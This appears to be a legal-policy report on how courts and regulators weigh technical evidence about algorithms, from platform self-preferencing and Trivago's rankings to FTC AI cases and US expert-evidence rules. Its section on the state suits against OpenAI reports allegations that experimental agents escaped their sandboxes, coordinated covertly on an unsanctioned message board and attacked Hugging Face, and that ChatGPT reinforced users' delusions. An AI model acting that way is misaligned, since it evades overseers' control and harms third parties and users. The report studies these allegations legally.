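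The KFTC had picked five algorithm changes out of dozens and inferred from them that Naver intended to restrict competition. The Supreme Court held that this inference was unlawful, because search companies ordinarily improve their algorithms through many rounds of adjustment. It also refused to presume intent just because Naver had studied how each change would affect the results. The court considered such testing consistent with normal business, although an authority might regard an internal test as nearly conclusive if it showed that a change would help the company's own sellers.

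The ruling also raised the standard for proving harm. The High Court had thought it enough that a risk to competition could not be entirely ruled out. The Supreme Court required a specific concern about effects in the marketplace business, such as higher prices, less innovation or fewer effective competitors. It noted that rival marketplaces had kept growing and new ones had entered. The High Court had not properly examined whether Naver's relatively fast growth came from the algorithm changes, fair competition or the expansion of the whole market. Before-and-after comparisons often have this problem, and more detail about the algorithm would not have solved it.

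The KFTC also failed to persuade the Court that Naver had deceived shoppers. Naver had told them which factors its default ranking considered and let them sort in other ways, such as by price. The Court thought that an average consumer would not rely on the default order alone to judge a product. It accepted that companies may design rankings around their own values and business strategies without disclosing them, although a deceptive algorithm could still be unlawful.

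The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in a separate case about Naver's video search, in which Naver had given some videos extra weight. Digital Today reports that the Court found no proof that viewers regarded higher-ranked videos as significantly better, and no evidence that the weighting hindered rational choices. Naver had argued that titles, thumbnails and content mattered more than rank. An experiment with human participants might have helped here, since the missing fact was about what people believed.

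The shopping case is still pending. Lee (2026) reports in *Naver self-preferencing case resumes in South Korea after Supreme Court remand* that new proceedings began at the Seoul High Court on 30 April 2026. There appears to be no later ruling.

The Kakao Mobility case concerned a criterion that looked neutral. The company runs the taxi-hailing app Kakao T and a franchise of affiliated taxis, Kakao T Blue. In February 2023 the KFTC announced that the company had secretly favoured affiliated drivers in its dispatch algorithm since it launched the franchise in 2019, as The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Mobility's 'Secret Preferential Treatment'* reports. Affiliated taxis got priority when a passenger called, while unaffiliated drivers received less profitable trips of under a kilometre, according to the summary in Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025). The KFTC fined the company 27.1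 billion won.

Much of the argument was about the acceptance rate, which is how often a driver takes the calls offered. The KFTC thought Kakao had designed its dispatch method to favour the franchise. Kakao said ranking drivers by acceptance rate discouraged them from picking only the best fares and made passengers more likely to find a taxi. The company also denied that changing the algorithm without notice implied any particular intent, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Mobility "Regret Fair Trade Commission's 'Call Steering' Judgment*, and described the algorithm as a trade secret. After winning in court, Kakao pointed out that it had used the acceptance rate before it had any affiliated taxis, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Seoul High Court Cancels 27.1 Billion Won Fine Against Kakao Mobility*. No test of the current algorithm could confirm or refute that timing.

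The Seoul High Court annulled the whole order in May 2025. Kim & Chang, which again represented the company, describes the court's reasoning in IFLR's *Kim & Chang Won Major Lawsuit Challenging KFTC's Ruling*. The court held that affiliated and unaffiliated taxis worked under such different terms that they were not comparable, so treating them differently was not discrimination. It also found that the KFTC had not clearly specified or substantiated what unaffiliated drivers had lost. The court considered the KFTC's figures on these drivers' reduced calls and income unreliable because they reflected factors unrelated to Kakao's conduct.

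A randomised experiment could have dealt with the unreliable figures. If Kakao had ignored the acceptance rate for a random tenth of calls, the difference in drivers' earnings on those calls would have measured the rate's effect, excluding any change in how drivers behaved. But no experiment would have shown that the two groups of drivers deserved equal treatment, because whether they were comparable was a legal judgment. The case was pending at the Supreme Court as of 29 November 2026, according to *과징금 취소돼도 남는 청구서⋯소송 수년, 비용ㆍ낙인은 기업 몫* (조, 2026), an article in the business daily Etoday. A second case, in which the KFTC accuses Kakao of blocking calls to rival franchises, was before the Seoul High Court.

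Coupang, an online retailer, is contesting the largest of these fines, 162.8 billion won. The KFTC alleged that between February 2019 and July 2023 the company manipulated its algorithm and adjusted rankings so that at least 64,250 of its private-label and directly sold products kept appearing at the top of search results. This evidence is on a much larger scale than five selected changes, but it leaves open why the products ranked highly. According to KED Global's *Coupang fined $102 mn for alleged search algorithm manipulation*, Coupang has argued that no authority in the world had previously penalised a retailer in this way over how it displays products.

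The case also concerns reviews written by Coupang's employees, which are easier to understand as deception than a ranking formula is. Lee (2026) reports in *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing* that the two sides interpreted the Naver judgment differently at a hearing in June 2026. They disagreed about whether a ranking should reflect a platform's business judgment or a product's objective quality. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

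The KFTC has gathered the kind of evidence about consumers that its earlier cases lacked. In an experiment it published in June 2026, 3,072 people shopped on a simulated platform. Moving the platform's own products to the top of the search results sharply raised purchases of them, and people chose them more often even when they cost 10% more, according to the newspaper report *“검색 상단 올렸더니 구매율 급증”…공정위, 플랫폼 자사우대 영향 확인* (서울신문, 2026). Most participants tended to finish shopping without leaving the first page.

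Because the experiment randomised what people saw, it is stronger evidence than traffic records that ranking affects choice. It is still likely to be of limited use in the pending cases. It cannot show that Naver's or Coupang's rankings weakened any actual competitor. Shoppers may also buy the first product for convenience without believing it is the best, and the Supreme Court's rulings on deception depended on what consumers believed.

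### Amazon's Buy Box

When several sellers offer the same product on Amazon, the company's algorithm chooses one of them for the Buy Box, the panel most shoppers buy from. Researchers have audited that choice from outside the company, but authorities have mostly brought cases about the rules around it.

Italy's competition authority fined Amazon about €1.13 billion in December 2021 after finding that it reserved important advantages, including the Prime label, for sellers who paid to use its warehouses and delivery service. Those advantages made sellers more visible and more likely to win the Buy Box. Amazon rejected the finding, saying that its logistics service was optional and that many sellers did without it. The case rested mainly on a condition of Amazon's programme, which the authority could establish without reconstructing the algorithm that selects the Buy Box winner.

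The European Commission investigated the criteria Amazon used to choose the winning offer for its Buy Box, and reached the preliminary view that they unduly favoured Amazon's retail business and sellers who used its logistics. Amazon disagreed but offered commitments, which the Commission made binding in December 2022. It promised to treat all sellers equally when ranking offers for the Buy Box, and to show a second offer when it differed enough from the first in price or delivery. Because the case ended in commitments, the Commission made no finding of infringement and no court examined its evidence.

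In 2026 Germany's Bundeskartellamt prohibited Amazon from using its price controls on independent sellers in all but exceptional cases. When Amazon's systems flagged a seller's price as too high, the company could remove the offer from the marketplace or keep it out of the Buy Box. Amazon defended the practice, saying it steered customers towards competitive prices. Amazon used the controls openly, so neither side needed a test to show that they existed. The two sides argued about whether a company that competes with its sellers should be able to apply them.

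### How often a test decided the matter

In none of these nine cases does an authority appear to have won because of a controlled test of the algorithm itself. The count treats Naver's shopping and video searches as separate cases and excludes Kakao's second case. Google Shopping comes closest, but its experimental evidence concerned how users respond to a result's position, and the case rested mostly on records of rankings and traffic. The 2026 Google Search decision rested mostly on visible design, and the Amazon cases mainly on the company's own rules and selection criteria.

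Documents and technical records established what Naver had changed, but the KFTC still lost at the Supreme Court because it had not proved intent, likely harm or deception. It also lost the Kakao case, where the court understood the dispatch method well enough to reach a view on it. These defeats suggest that inside access is not enough to decide a case. They do not show that authorities can do without it, because the KFTC could hardly have identified Naver's changes over eight years from search results alone.

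Better testing could have addressed some of the weaknesses that the Korean courts found. An authority that sets its sample of algorithm changes or test questions in advance is less likely to be accused of picking the worst five. Randomisation would also separate the effects of a company's conduct from other influences on sales or earnings, but a court would still have to decide which sellers or drivers deserve equal treatment.

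Authorities' choice of cases may partly explain why tests were not decisive in any of these nine. It is safer to base a case on a box at the top of a page or a condition in a seller programme than on a suspected preference that nobody has written down. If a model learned favouritism from old sales data, there might be no such box or condition, and an authority would have to rely on tests more than any of these cases required.

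## What consumer protection cases about algorithms and AI have rested on

Measurements have mattered more in consumer protection cases than in the competition cases about rankings and dispatch. When a company advertises the best price or 98% accuracy, the authority can test the product against that claim, and it does not have to show any effect on rivals or markets. But most of these cases settled, so courts have examined very few of the measurements.

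### Trivago's hotel rankings

Australia's case against Trivago is the main exception. Trivago runs a website that compares hotel prices. For each hotel, it collects offers from several booking sites and displays one, the "Top Position Offer", in large green type. Booking sites pay Trivago a fee, which they set by bidding, whenever a user clicks on their offer. These fees are Trivago's main source of revenue. In its television adverts, Trivago promised to help people find "the ideal hotel for the best price".

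In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), the Commission argued that Trivago's display implied that the top offer was the cheapest or had some other advantage, when the main reason for the offer's position was the fee the booking site paid. Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia found that Trivago had given users this impression and that it was misleading. Trivago had already admitted a separate allegation, that it misled people by promising a quick and easy way to find the cheapest rates.

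Each side called a computer scientist. Both experts worked with details of the algorithm and with Trivago's data for three dates and four cities. They agreed that the algorithm scored each offer based on its price, the fee and several other inputs, and put the offer with the highest score in the top position.

They also agreed that Trivago had placed a more expensive offer above a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. This became the best-known number in the case, but the difference in price was often tiny. The top offer was more than 1% above the cheapest in 36.9% of listings, and more than 10% above it in 11.3%. The 66.8% also counted offers that users never saw because Trivago had filtered them out, for example because the fee was too low. The figure therefore does not measure how often a cheaper offer was visible on the page, although hiding a cheaper offer can also mislead someone looking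 for the best price.

According to another agreed figure, when the top offer was not the cheapest, it carried a higher fee for Trivago than the cheapest offer 95.9% of the time. The experts accepted that differences in the fee best explained these choices of top offer.

The two experts disagreed about whether price or the fee mattered more overall. The ACCC's expert, Mr Bajanov, trained a machine-learning model to predict which offers had won the top position. In his model, the fee had a relative importance of 53% to 59%, and price no more than 1%. Trivago's expert, Professor Parkes, changed the inputs to the algorithm and observed how the winning offer changed. By his method, price had an importance of 45.5% to 60%, and the fee 33.8% to 44.8%.

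Parkes explained the gap by describing apartments in his own neighbourhood. Tenants there care so much about price that nobody can charge more than the others, so rents are all about the same. A statistical analysis would therefore wrongly suggest that tenants care more about natural light than about price. He argued that booking sites had likewise converged on similar prices, so the fee decided between offers that were nearly tied.

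Both experts accepted that their methods answered different questions and that each was valid for its own question. The judge did not choose between them, because the fee was a very significant factor even on Parkes's figures. He also doubted that "tie-breaker" was the right word when the top offer cost much more than the cheapest.

The same disagreement could easily arise over the retailer's shopping assistant. One expert might analyse past recommendations while another ran controlled tests, and they could rank the causes in opposite orders without either making a mistake. An authority would be safer if both methods supported its case.

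Parkes also offered an innocent explanation for the rankings. He found 85 listings in which the top offer cost at least 1% more than the cheapest, and compared the two offers on features such as free cancellation and breakfast. These features differed in 87% of cases, and the statistically significant differences favoured the top offer. He inferred that booking sites bid more for their better deals, so the fee indicated quality. The judge was not persuaded, because the algorithm itself did not use these features, neither expert knew how booking sites set their bids, and Parkes had not estimated what the features were worth to a traveller.

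Trivago called none of its employees to give evidence. One input to the algorithm depended heavily on a "landing page score", which Trivago had described as a measure of the quality of a booking site's web page. Neither expert had been able to examine how Trivago calculated the score, and the judge refused to accept that it worked as described. According to Trivago's answers to an information request from the regulator, the ACCC, users clicked on a top offer in about 20 million sessions over 13 months, while the list of further deals appeared in only 4.7 million. The judge treated these figures as support for the ACCC's argument about how prominent the top offer was.

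In *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed Trivago's appeal. In April 2022, the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million in penalties. The ACCC emphasised that the 66.8% figure came from Trivago's own data.

The expert evidence established what the algorithm did. To find the rankings deceptive, the court also had to decide what the adverts and page design led people to expect, and whether Trivago had told them enough about the fees. If Trivago had prominently explained that booking sites paid for position, the same expert evidence would have done much less to show deception.

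### Tests that contradicted an advertised claim

The US FTC has brought at least 13 cases since 2023 over deceptive claims about AI or other automated tools, according to *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases* (Atleson, 2025). Atleson, a former FTC attorney, led one of them. In two of these cases, the FTC compared a company's advertising with test results that were already public.

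IntelliVision sold facial recognition software, including to makers of home security systems. It advertised "Zero gender or racial bias" and told trade customers that its accuracy was among the highest on the market. In its complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the FTC relied on tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government body that compares face-recognition algorithms from many developers. IntelliVision had submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023. Their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The algorithms also ranked outside the top 100 on false non-match rate, which is how often a system fails to match two images of the same person.

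The ranking is good evidence against a claim to be among the most accurate. The evidence of bias is less detailed, since the FTC did not say how large the differences between groups were. But any consistent difference would contradict a claim of zero bias, so IntelliVision's absolute wording made the FTC's case easier. The FTC also did not say whether the versions NIST tested were the same as those in customers' products. IntelliVision could have disputed that they were if the case had gone to trial.

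Other allegations did not depend on NIST. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision advertised training its software on millions of faces but had used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of them. Evidence for that would normally come from company records. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate tests to support its claim that a photo or video could not fool the software. Under the US substantiation rule, a company needs adequate evidence before it makes such a claim, so the FTC did not have to show that it could fool the software.

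Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had developed the model behind the tool for an undergraduate thesis and published it online. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia entries, and promoted the tool for checking marketing copy and text from several other AI models.

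The students had tested the model on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture, and posted the results. Workado took its 98.3% from the academic tests. On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model identified only 53.2% of the AI-written passages. The FTC did not need to run its own test or demand the model from Workado, because both the model and the results were public.

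The FTC's press release described the widely quoted figure of 53% as the accuracy of Workado's detector on general-purpose content, but the complaint gives it as the share of AI-written text that the detector caught. If a detector examines 1,000 AI-written and 1,000 human-written texts, catches 532 of the first group and wrongly flags 42 of the second, it is right 74.5% of the time. The FTC compared Workado's tool to a coin toss, but a coin toss would wrongly flag about 500 of the human-written texts. Both 53% and 74.5% are far below the 98% Workado advertised, so the confusion makes no difference to the claim against the company. It could matter in a closer case, and a company's expert would point it out.

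IntelliVision and Workado both settled with the FTC, so no judge considered whether NIST's ranking or the students' thesis was good enough evidence. Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the order in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025).

The settlements mostly require companies to have better evidence for future claims. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech's Unbacked Claims* (2024) reports that IntelliVision may not claim its software lacks bias without "competent and reliable testing". The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) states that Workado must have evidence that is sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness, and must post a description of it online within a day of making a claim. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, also wanted Workado to submit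 its claims to an independent auditor, but the proposed order did not require that. Workado can choose its own tests, although the FTC may demand the records.

States have brought similar cases about generative AI. Atleson mentions a 2024 settlement between the Texas attorney general and Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that its accuracy figures were probably wrong. Such a claim is harder to check than Workado's because the rate depends on which errors count as severe and who judges them.

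All of these companies made specific claims. Atleson notes that a vague promise of higher productivity may be puffery, while a promise of a particular increase invites scrutiny. An authority therefore has much less to test when a retailer calls its assistant "helpful" than when it advertises that the assistant finds the lowest price in nine of ten searches.

### Rite Aid and the missing tests

Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. The system alerted employees to matches. Rite Aid did not tell shoppers about the system, so the FTC's 2023 case against the company did not rest on comparing an advertised accuracy rate with actual results.

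The FTC instead brought an unfairness claim. It alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the technology's accuracy before using it and had not tracked how often the alerts were wrong. A company taking reasonable care would presumably do both before letting staff act on the alerts, so the absence of tests was evidence of the wrongdoing itself, not just a gap in the company's defence.

Unfairness also requires actual or likely injury, so the FTC described what had happened in the stores. Employees acting on false matches had followed customers, searched them, ordered them to leave or called the police. The FTC could identify some alerts as implausible without an accuracy study, such as those that flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

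Rite Aid disagreed with the allegations but settled and accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance, so again no court tested the FTC's theory at trial.

IntelliVision submitted its software to NIST and had the results used against it, which might discourage other companies from testing for problems. But the Rite Aid case suggests that not testing can also lead to a case, at least where mistakes can seriously harm people. It would be less useful against a retailer that hadn't checked whether its assistant favoured the house brand, because paying slightly too much for a kettle is much less serious than being searched by the police.

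### The FTC's proposed statement on suppressed accuracy

The FTC's proposed policy statement on the suppression of accuracy addresses companies that have made no measurable promise. Its theory is that these companies implicitly promise to aim for the best output, so one that secretly pursued another objective could be deceiving its users even without a slogan like Trivago's.

Trivago's ranking served an undisclosed commercial objective alongside the user's interest in price. The Australian court could measure the effect of that objective because there was an obvious benchmark, the cheapest offer for the same hotel. Many questions put to a chatbot have no such benchmark. Experts may disagree about which answer to a political question is accurate. Commercial questions are usually easier, but even "Which kettle is best?" can have several reasonable answers.

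One way around this is to compare the system with itself. Suppose the retailer's assistant has a hidden instruction to favour the house brand. An evaluator could give the assistant the same 1,000 requests with and without the instruction. If it recommends the house brand 700 times with the instruction and 450 times without it, the instruction raises the recommendation rate by 25 percentage points. The evaluator can measure this effect without knowing which kettle is best, but the authority would still have to show that the extra recommendations served shoppers worse.

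An outsider normally cannot remove a hidden instruction, so this test would require the company's cooperation or an order compelling it. The test becomes much harder if the objective came from training, because the evaluator would need a comparable model that had not received the disputed training, and the company might not have one.

The FTC would also have to separate deliberate steering from ordinary error. Repeated tests can help, because random mistakes should sometimes favour the retailer and sometimes its rivals, while a hidden objective should push the answers in one direction. But a model that learned from lopsided sales data would also err in one direction, without anyone intending it. To show that the steering was deliberate, the FTC would probably need the instruction itself, the training plan or messages about them. It would also need evidence, perhaps from a survey, that users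 expected something else and that the difference mattered to them.

The trade group ACT has asked the FTC for roughly this kind of concrete evidence. The request seems reasonable, and an authority that could produce such evidence would often have a good case under existing law. The implied-promise theory, which Sayyed criticises, matters most when a company has made no specific promise. The FTC would then have to prove what users expected with little help from the company's own statements.

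The FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since comments closed in July. Even a final statement would only describe how the agency intends to apply Section 5, and a court could reject the theory the first time the FTC relied on it.

### The state suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general are suing OpenAI under their own consumer protection laws over the behaviour of a general-purpose chatbot, without waiting for the FTC. No court has yet decided whether the allegations described here are true.

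Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's complaint, *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), begins by citing OpenAI's own web page on parental controls and responding "Not so." The basic approach is the same as in Workado, starting with what the company told the public and then trying to show that the product is different.

Eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They say ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they also accuse OpenAI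 of misleading consumers about safety and failing to disclose known risks. Texas has brought a similar suit and also alleges that the chatbot is addictive to children, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

Neither account of the eight suits mentions a behavioural evaluation as the basis for these allegations. The states could use the record of a conversation to prove that ChatGPT gave a particular person dangerous advice. To prove that OpenAI designed it to be too agreeable, they would need to show a pattern, and a test would be more useful for that. An evaluator could, for example, present the model with many versions of a delusional belief and count how often it endorses them. Researchers have begun to measure manipulation in similar ways, though linking such a score to actual harm is harder.

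OpenAI's system cards, its published reports on testing new models, could help either side. If a card recorded that a model often agreed with delusional users, the states could use it to show that OpenAI knew about the risk. OpenAI could reply that publishing the card disclosed the problem. The Trivago case suggests that the success of this reply would depend partly on whether ordinary users were likely to see the information, and few people read a long technical report before asking a chatbot for advice.

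OpenAI responded to the suits by citing its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, which it described as "industry-leading". It added that no system can be perfect. A court might accept that no system is perfect and still find that the company had overstated how safe ChatGPT was. Examples of serious harm would not by themselves prove that OpenAI's claims were misleading if it had described the risks fairly.

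The states want more than better warnings. Xinhua reports that their demands include restrictions on developing self-improving models unless the models' alignment with human values can be demonstrated. The company would bear the burden of proof, but the court would have to decide what counts as a demonstration, and alignment has no equivalent of NIST's face-recognition ranking.

California's suit, filed on 16 November, is about OpenAI's research systems rather than conversations with ChatGPT. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the incident, accusing it of operating without reasonable controls. Six of the eight states that sued in October had signed that letter.

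*The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, the California Attorney General's complaint, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. The state argues that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI failed to follow its own policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and also alleges a public nuisance. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants an injunction, the return of money that people lost and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

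California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state attributes this figure to an admission OpenAI made to the attorney general's office, not to an outside evaluation. A company can't easily dispute its own admission, but the number means little without a definition of losing control, which could cover anything from a blocked attempt to open a website to a successful attack. California also accuses OpenAI of withholding details of the incidents when responding to the state's subpoenas.

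An outside investigation could support the allegation that hundreds of agents had coordinated the attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. California makes the allegation in the opening paragraphs of its complaint and does not credit METR there. But METR's findings are directly relevant to whether OpenAI's testing environment was as secure as the company had suggested.

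METR's findings are less useful for the rest of the deception claim, because they cover what the agents did and cannot establish what customers understood from OpenAI's assurances or whether those assurances affected their choices. Someone who subscribes to ChatGPT for help with spreadsheets may never have thought about how OpenAI isolates its experiments. The nuisance claim fits the incident better because it concerns danger to the public rather than a purchase.

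OpenAI says it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. It points to a detailed technical report, an independent report it commissioned, and stronger safeguards across its research systems. It also argues that California has singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That argument may be relevant to whether the attack was foreseeable, but it is not a response to the allegation that OpenAI's own assurances were untrue.

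## What courts require of technical evidence, and who must prove what

Most of the consumer cases settled before anyone had to defend a measurement in court. A company that doesn't settle can ask the court to exclude a measurement (admissibility) or argue that it proves little (weight). US federal courts often rule on admissibility before trial. EU courts have no such stage and treat almost everything as a matter of weight.

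### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert opinions in US federal courts. The side offering a qualified expert must persuade the judge that each of four things is more likely than not:

1. The expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
2. The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
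3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The phrase "more likely than not" dates from an amendment in December 2023. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts rule changes for the federal judiciary, explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of weight. The amendment also reworded the fourth requirement to stop experts from claiming more than their methods support. An expert who swaps the seller's name on a kettle listing could therefore say that the name changes what the assistant recommends, but could not use that test to say that the retailer designed the assistant to favour its own brand.

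Judges assess the reliability of expert testimony mainly with factors from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). They ask whether the technique can be tested and has been, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether the relevant experts generally accept it. The Court meant these factors as a flexible guide. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), it added that a judge may exclude an opinion if only the expert's word connects it to the data. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to assess reliability to testimony from engineers and other technical experts, so it also covers computer scientists who evaluate models.

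Some state courts use the older *Frye* test, under which they consider only whether a technique is generally accepted. Florida adopted *Daubert* in 2019, while California courts still require general acceptance when a scientific technique is new. Florida and California could therefore face different tests in their suits against OpenAI if both cases stay in state court.

The choice of test may matter less than it appears. Cen and colleagues found that courts in the TrueAllele disputes mostly refused to order disclosure of the DNA software's source code under either test. In one, the Nebraska Supreme Court applied Daubert and found the software generally reliable without requiring independent testing of its code. A court that takes this view is unlikely to reject a behavioural evaluation merely because the evaluator never saw the model's weights. However, US courts have tended to be stricter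 with experts in civil cases than with the prosecution's forensic experts, so an authority may not receive the same leniency.

### The kettle test under the Daubert factors

Suppose an expert for the FTC runs the kettle test and finds that the retailer's name raises recommendations from 40 to 70 per 100 runs.

The test is strong on testability, because it could have shown no effect and the retailer can repeat it. But the expert has to specify what she tested. Dellefave (2026), a litigator summarising the federal judges' reference manual, lists the possibilities as the sensors, the algorithm, the math, the training data or the system as a whole. In this case, the expert might have tested the public service or only the model behind it. Afroze (2026) writes in *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* that good performance on curated test cases does not establish how a system performs in real conditions.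 The retailer's expert would make the same point if the prompts did not resemble what shoppers type.

Sampling error is one of two quantities that could count as the error rate. The 30-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 43 points if the runs are independent. If the seller's name made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 50,000 such tests, which is a better figure than is available for much expert evidence.

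The other quantity is how often the whole method reports favouritism in an assistant that has none. To measure this, the expert could build 50 neutral assistants and 50 slanted ones and have a colleague run the test without knowing which were which. If the test flagged three of the neutral assistants and missed five of the slanted ones, its false-positive rate would be 6% and its miss rate 10%. Evaluators rarely report such figures. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) identifies an unstable or unknown error rate as the critical weakness of watermark detection, a different technique that looks for hidden signals in AI-generated content.

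Courts don't always insist on detailed error rates. Afroze criticises a 2021 federal appeals decision, *United States v. Gissantaner*, for admitting the results of another DNA program without separate error rates for simple and complex samples. An evaluation of a shopping assistant has a similar gap if the expert tested only kettles but the authority alleges favouritism across the whole shop.

The evaluation is weakest on standards, because there is no accepted standard for how many products to test, how to word the prompts or what counts as a recommendation. IntelliVision's rivals had all gone through the same NIST procedure, but shopping assistants have no equivalent. An expert can partly make up for the lack of a standard by writing down the procedure before seeing any results.

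On peer review, the general method has a long record. Researchers have sent employers identical CVs under different names, and US housing authorities have used matched pairs of testers to detect discrimination. But a given evaluation will often be unpublished. Dellefave reports that credible peer review of AI evidence requires the algorithm, the weights and the training data. That makes sense when a party relies on an AI system's conclusion, as with a DNA match. But in the kettle test the assistant is the object of study, so a reviewer mainly needs the prompts, outputs and scoring rules.

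General acceptance depends on how much the expert claims. Few scientists would dispute that changing one input and comparing the results can show the effect of that input. Scientists agree much less on whether a score for a broad trait such as manipulativeness measures that trait. Findings about circuits inside a model would be even harder to defend, because they can change with the analyst's settings.

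A judge who applied these factors would probably admit the kettle test as evidence about the seller's name and the version tested. Wider conclusions would need more evidence.

### When an evaluator has to testify

An FTC investigator can testify as an ordinary witness and show the court screenshots of the assistant's answers. But the FTC would normally need an expert to testify that the seller's name caused the answers to differ. The expert must provide a written report and answer the other side's questions under oath.

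Publishing an evaluation does not remove the need for a witness. A published study is hearsay if a party offers it to prove its own findings, because its author is not in court to answer questions. A testifying expert may still rely on it under Rule 703 if other experts in the field would reasonably do so, although the rule limits what the jury hears about it. California could have an expert rely on METR's findings about the attack on Hugging Face, or call someone from METR to testify.

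Government reports and a company's own statements are easier to use. The findings of an official investigation are generally admissible in civil cases unless the other side shows they are untrustworthy. The FTC could have argued that this rule covered NIST's tests of IntelliVision's software. The hearsay rule does not apply when an authority offers a company's own statement against that company. OpenAI's system cards would qualify, as would the admission about losing control of its agents if California can prove OpenAI made it.

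The Advisory Committee proposed Rule 707 to apply the standards of Rule 702 to AI output presented in court without an expert. Its members worried that a party could avoid Rule 702 by having a witness who merely "pressed the button" present the output of a facial recognition system.

Rule 707 would probably not cover the assistant's kettle recommendations, because the authority would offer them as examples of the retailer's conduct, not as expert opinion about kettles. The rule would matter more if the evaluator used a second AI model to score thousands of conversations for manipulation. An expert who relied on those scores would have to defend them under Rule 702. If the authority offered the scores without an expert, Rule 707 would apply.

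Harris (2026), in *Who Cross-Examines the Algorithm?*, asks whether a language model's answers should be disqualified as evidence because they vary. This concern, like ACT's similar objection, applies less to a rate measured over many runs than to a single answer.

The proposal has stalled. *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, by the law firm Proskauer, reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. Critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

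In May 2026 the committee revised the text but decided not to send it out for a new round of comments. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The accompanying note would have courts consider the following, among other things:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
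- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce its output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it

According to the note, a court should usually find that the system's reliability has not been shown if nobody can explain how it reached its result. The note would allow an expert to overcome this by explaining how the system was trained and providing evidence, such as validation studies, that its error rate is low. This would favour a scoring model with a good record on known cases over one with an appealing account of its internal workings but no such record.

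In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said that no version of the rule could take effect for more than three years. The Judicial Conference's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), issued in August, includes changes to two other evidence rules but not Rule 707. The committee planned an October symposium on the draft rule. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged it to discuss whether a party can properly challenge AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The judiciary now seems close to shelving its AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

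### Cases before the FTC's own judge

The FTC can also bring a case before an administrative law judge within the agency, where the Federal Rules of Evidence are not binding. Under the FTC's own rules, the judge admits evidence that is relevant, material and reliable, and may accept hearsay if it is reliable enough. An evaluator's written report could therefore be admitted more easily than in federal court, though the company can still ask to cross-examine the evaluator. The judge may use Daubert as a guide. A federal appeals court reviewing the case accepts the FTC's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them.

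Even in federal court, admissibility matters less when a judge decides the case alone, as usually happens when the government seeks an injunction. The judge can admit questionable expert testimony and then give it little weight. Jury trials are riskier because, as Dellefave notes, jurors may assume that anything a computer produces is true.

### Standards of proof in Europe

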